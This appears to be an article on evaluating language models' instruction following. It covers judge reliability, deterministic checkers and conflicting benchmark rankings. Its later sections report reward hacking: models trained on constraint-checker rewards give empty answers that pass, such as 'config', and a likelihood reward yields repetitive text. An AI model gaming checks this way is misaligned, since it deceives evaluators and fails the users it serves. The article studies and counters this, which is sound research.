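A model judge adds a component that can change or disappear. MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate, used a group of model judges in version 1.0, but Messing notes that MLCommons has used a single evaluator of its own since version 1.2. If a provider withdraws a commercial judge, a second team must use a different one. The team can still compare models fairly by having the new judge score every model's saved responses, but it can't add the new judge's scores to the old table. A team can keep using a judge whose weights it has downloaded, though the software that runs the judge can still vary.

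More prompts don't remove the effect of relying on one judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the variation in judges' scores into parts. Leaving out the smaller terms, reliability is:

reliability = V_model / ( V_model + V_prompt / n_prompts + V_judge / n_judges )

V_model is the variance due to real differences between models. V_prompt reflects how much the models' relative scores change from one prompt to another, and V_judge how much they change from one judge to another. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the V_prompt term disappears but V_judge remains. When six current judges graded MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, V_judge limited the reliability of a single judge to 0.798, just under the usual target of 0.8.

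The limit on reliability depends on the form of the question. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers in both orders, so one judge was enough. This reliability concerns differences between models, so a shift that raises or lowers every score equally does not affect it. A new judge might therefore preserve a ranking while changing all the win rates, as happened when Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on AlpacaEval.

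A small lead can be statistically insignificant even when the judging is reliable. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers and found that 70% were smaller than their benchmarks could resolve. Of 628 papers checked, fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

Caching can also make repeated judgements look more consistent than they are. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a saved copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of repeats.

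Using several judges costs more, but the first few give most of the benefit. On AILuminate, Messing estimates that moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### What still varies with a deterministic checker

Scoring responses with a checker removes the variation that a judge introduces. Zhou and colleagues collected GPT-4's IFEval responses in November 2023, and anyone who ran the original code on those responses would get 76.89% again. New responses from the model would probably get a different score.

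In a 2026 experiment, Yoon and colleagues ran six trained models three times each on IFBench. The standard deviation of a model's scores ranged from 0.19 to 2.19 points, and none of this variation came from the checkers. On the same responses, GPT-5.6 Sol's average quality ratings varied by at most 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 10. A fixed judge can therefore give quite stable averages too, but only while that version of the judge is available.

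One of these models scored 43.33 ± 0.88, the mean and standard deviation over three runs. The standard deviation doesn't include the error from the choice of IFBench's 300 prompts, which stayed the same in every run. A developer can publish each response with its verdict, along with the details that *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* recommends recording, including the model version, settings, number of runs and date. A second team can then rerun the checker on the old responses to confirm the scoring, and generate new ones to see how much the model itself varies.

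## Do the three families agree about which model is better?

The three families mostly agree when some models are much stronger than others. They disagree more often about copies of one model trained on different data, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing how to train. Two tests can each give repeatable scores and still rank the same models in opposite orders. A disagreement may mean that one test is flawed or that the tests measure different abilities.

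### Models of very different strength

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared benchmark rankings of 23 models with Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking from April 2025. The last column of the table averages each benchmark's ranking with IFEval's.

| Benchmark | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | – |
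| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

IFEval's programs don't measure the quality of a response, yet its ranking matched visitors' votes about as closely as Arena-Hard's did. This is probably because stronger models tend to be better at both meeting constraints and writing good answers. The 23 models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to much weaker ones such as Gemma 2 2B, and most reasonable tests would rank those two correctly.

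Closely matched models are harder to rank. Among the ten models that Chatbot Arena ranked highest, the same published scores correlate only weakly with the Arena ranking, at about 0.4 for IFEval and 0.3 for Arena-Hard. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a model's rank can differ widely between tests. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models, at 92.2% compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o ranked 20 places higher on Chatbot Arena.

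*Inverse IFEval* shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top on both its benchmark and IFEval, but most other models' ranks differed considerably between the two.

*Style Outweighs Substance* compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which both measure preferences, had a correlation of 0.81. Their correlations with HELM and LiveBench, two broad collections of questions with known answers, were 0.40 to 0.68. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so this is weak evidence that preference tests and tests with known answers disagree.

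### Research tasks and users' requests

Copies of one model give clearer evidence, because they differ only in their training data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues tested their tuned copies of GPT-3 on unseen research tasks and on 252 user-style requests. On the research tasks, the copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions beat the one trained on instructions that GPT-3 had generated, by 49.5 to 39.9. On the user-style requests, human raters scored the copy trained on GPT-3's instructions much higher.

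The oldest InstructGPT and the copy trained on research tasks also ranked differently on the two tests. InstructGPT scored lower on Super-NaturalInstructions, at 40.8, but did better on users' requests. On those requests, it gave acceptable responses about five percentage points more often than the copy trained on generated instructions.

Each test favoured models whose training data resembled it. Super-NaturalInstructions uses the same style and format for its training and test tasks, and the user-style test may have a smaller bias of the same kind. GPT-3 generated the instructions in the other training set from 175 seed tasks written by the researchers and their lab colleagues, and some of the same researchers wrote the 252 user-style test requests. The average ROUGE-L similarity between a seed instruction and the closest test instruction was 0.34 for the user-style requests and 0.21 for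 Super-NaturalInstructions.

This resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that models tuned on academic tasks did badly on customers' prompts, which weren't written as tests. A difference in ability is therefore the better explanation, although ROUGE-L's penalty for extra words may have widened the gap on the research tasks.

The two tests also led to different conclusions about how much training data is enough. The benefit of more generated data levelled off after hundreds of instructions when models were tested on Super-NaturalInstructions, but continued until about 16,000 when they were tested on users' requests, so a developer who relied on the research tasks alone would have stopped adding data much too early.

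*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a similar disagreement involving IFEval. Selecting a small, high-quality part of a training set improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set worked better on IFEval. The paper suggests that following constraints depends more on covering many kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example.

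### Win rates and longer answers

Wang, Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison of training data using LLaMA and twelve public datasets. The table shows some of the 13-billion-parameter model's results, as percentages, on knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and the original AlpacaEval, which does not control for length.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
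| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca instructions, GPT-4 responses | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

A model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions and one trained on ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by chatbot users, had almost the same MMLU score, but their AlpacaEval win rates were 66 points apart. MMLU tests knowledge, not instruction following, so the similar scores show only that a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

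Across the trained models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 judged responses simply by counting tokens, since it performs well on other tasks, and fuller answers may also be better.

Some of the gap does reflect ability. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions cut LLaMA's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 4.0%, while training on ShareGPT raised it to 27.0%. ShareGPT's responses are about nine times as long on average, and a model trained on short answers may stop writing out the steps a problem needs, which a user who asked for an explanation would also notice.

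But the win rate also depended on something besides ability. The 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model won 70.5% of its comparisons. Tülu 65B, which is five times as large and was trained on a mixture that included ShareGPT, won 61.8%, although it solved 59.0% of the GSM8K problems and the smaller model solved 27.0%.

Human ratings also reversed one of AlpacaEval's orderings. The 7-billion-parameter Tülu had a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). But when people judged each response separately, they found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. The larger model seems to have given more adequate answers but fewer impressive ones. A tenant who needs a usable letter to the landlord might reasonably choose it.

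The choice of opponent can also hide a difference between models. In 2022, human raters found a large gap between copies of GPT-3 trained on generated instructions and copies trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. LLaMA models trained on the same two kinds of data had win rates of 5.0% and 4.2% against Davinci-003. The base models and judges were different, but both LLaMA models also lost almost every comparison, and a win rate doesn't show which of two losing answers was better.

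*Style Outweighs Substance* tested more directly what a model judge rewards. The researchers altered the responses of a highly rated model and ran Arena-Hard's scoring again, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

- Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%.
- Shortening the responses, with an instruction to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%.
- Making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

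The small penalty for false statements shows a flaw in the judge, since few users would rather have a wrong answer than a short one. The last two results don't show a flaw on their own, because a reader might well prefer a fuller or friendlier answer. A stronger judge might catch more of the errors. AlpacaEval therefore disagrees with the other tests partly because the models really differ in how well they handle open-ended requests, and partly because the judge overvalues their style.

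### Meeting a constraint without answering the request

Checkers don't reward length, but they can pass an answer that has no useful content. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B using checkers, its scores on IFEval and IFBench rose, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by at most 2.3 points, so the model had not lost much knowledge or reasoning ability.

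Qwen2.5-7B, trained on constraint checkers without any earlier instruction tuning, was a more extreme case. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, nine points more than the trained Tülu model, but won only 1.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text is unlikely to have that form, so a model that obeys the constraint will write a worse one. But AlpacaEval isn't built around such constraints, so the fall in the model's win rate there suggests that it had also become worse at answering ordinary requests.

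Adding the general-quality reward described earlier brought the win rate back up to 31.6%. This reversed most of the loss but also most of the gain on IFBench.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in leading models in 2026. They gave each model's IFBench responses two scores:

- Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts on which the response passes the checkers, using the loose measure.
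- Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 for how well the response answers the request, averaged over GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges.

Models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models compared gave high-quality answers to the request alone, so these weren't weaker models. Adding the constraint lowered quality, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied constraints most often.

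On one request, the judges' rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro's response fell from 9.33 to 2.00 when a constraint was added. Given only the request, the model wrote a substantive explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check. The constraint didn't force the model to leave out the explanation, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

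In this case, the IFBench score is misleading if readers take it to be the share of instructions a model follows. It measures only the share of prompts whose constraints the model meets.

### How training widens the gap

Yoon and colleagues also compared three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. Afterward, all three satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included other tasks besides constraints, so this comparison can't show that the checkers caused the decline.

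To test the cause, the researchers trained Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 using only the checkers' reward. They trained each Qwen3 model both with and without its thinking mode. Across the five settings, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, and average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Responses that newly passed the checks were 2.05 points worse than the failed responses they replaced. Even on prompts that a model had passed before training, quality fell by 1.26 points. For example, one prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a proper explanation and passed. After training, its whole response was "config", which also passed.

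Constraint satisfaction rose most, and quality fell most, for constraints on individual words, which the original models had done worst on. Responses also became much shorter there, which makes it easier to avoid repeating a word.

### What the checkers' reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, to show what is missing from the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. Then:

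p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the response given the whole prompt. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The term log p(c | y, x) is high when the response meets the constraints, and the checkers' reward stands in for it. The other term, log p(y | x), is high when the response would be a likely answer to the request on its own, and the checkers don't measure it. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets every constraint but is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

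The missing term can come from a copy of the model saved before training. For a response of n tokens, the average log-likelihood is:

ℓ = [ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n) ] / n

Each p is the probability that the saved copy assigns to a token, given the request without its constraints and the tokens before it. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on the checkers lowered the average ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

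But a high likelihood doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Yoon and colleagues added a reward that rose with ℓ, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The average ℓ rose to −0.68 and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after training on the checkers alone.

### Rewarding a normal range

Their remedy, called CALIF, rewards a response for having a likelihood within a normal range, not for having the highest one. It works as follows:

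1. Before training, the model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone.
2. The saved copy calculates ℓ for both, given the request alone. The response to the full prompt sets the lower limit, and the response to the request alone sets the upper limit.
3. During training, a response below the lower limit gets only the checkers' reward, which is the share of constraints it meets.
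4. A response between the limits gets the same reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
5. A response above the upper limit gets nothing, because it is probably repetitive.

If the lower limit is above the upper one, no response gets the bonus, and responses above the upper limit still get nothing.

Suppose the tenant asks for a letter to their landlord that is under 120 words and ends with "Kind regards". A reply of just "Kind regards" meets both constraints and is probably below the lower limit, so it gets a reward of 1. A normal letter that meets both gets 1.1, which is enough to favour it because training compares responses to the same prompt. But a normal letter that exceeds the word limit gets only 0.6, so CALIF would still give the two-word reply a higher reward than a useful letter with one fault.

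The table gives averages over the five settings.

| | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers' reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction without lowering quality, possibly just by holding the model closer to its original behaviour. Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-1.7B by training on the checkers alone with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%, compared with 28.78% under CALIF.

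Both limits were necessary. Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16, about the same as with the checkers' reward alone. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of these responses. It also compared CALIF's responses with those of the models trained on checkers alone, seeing each pair in both orders. CALIF won 78% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Length may explain part of this advantage, since model judges tend to rate longer answers higher and training on the checkers shortens answers.

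### Results on rubric benchmarks

Rubric benchmarks are a separate check because their judges test for particular requirements instead of rating general quality. Yoon and colleagues tested the five settings on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF's complex single requests for which the response met every criterion.

| Model | Before training | Checkers' reward alone | CALIF |
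|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 | 12.4 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7 | 28.4 | 32.9 |

On average, training on the checkers alone raised IFBench scores by 18 points but lowered rubric scores by 0.7. The change in rubric scores varied widely between models. Qwen3-1.7B got clearly worse without thinking, while Qwen3-4B improved when it reasoned first. Constraint tests and rubrics therefore do not always conflict.

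The three benchmarks have nine measures in total, which gives 45 comparisons with the original models across five settings. CALIF improved the score in 40 of them, and the checkers' reward alone did so in 14. Six of those 14 came from Qwen3-4B with thinking.

ComplexBench shows both effects in a single model, because it scores the format of a response separately from its usefulness and accuracy. After training on the checkers, Tülu 3 8B rose from 51.4 to 55.4 on format but fell from 58.9 to 50.0 on usefulness and accuracy. With CALIF, it gained almost as much on format, reaching 55.1, and dropped only 0.3 points on usefulness and accuracy, to 58.6. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different abilities and that a model can gain one without losing the other.

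Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of the same disagreement with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on IFTrain's checkers raised the model's scores by 5.2 points on IFEval and 16.0 on IFBench, but lowered them by 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench. The two losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the large gain on IFBench didn't carry over to the rubrics.

Training on their own data, which also rewards the content of a response, avoided the losses but raised scores on other tests very little. The model's score on LIFT-Bench nearly doubled, from 42.3 to 82.2, while it gained 0.9 points on AdvancedIF, 0.8 on IFBench and 0.3 on ComplexBench. As with GPT-3 in 2022, each set of training data mainly raised scores on the test that most resembled it.
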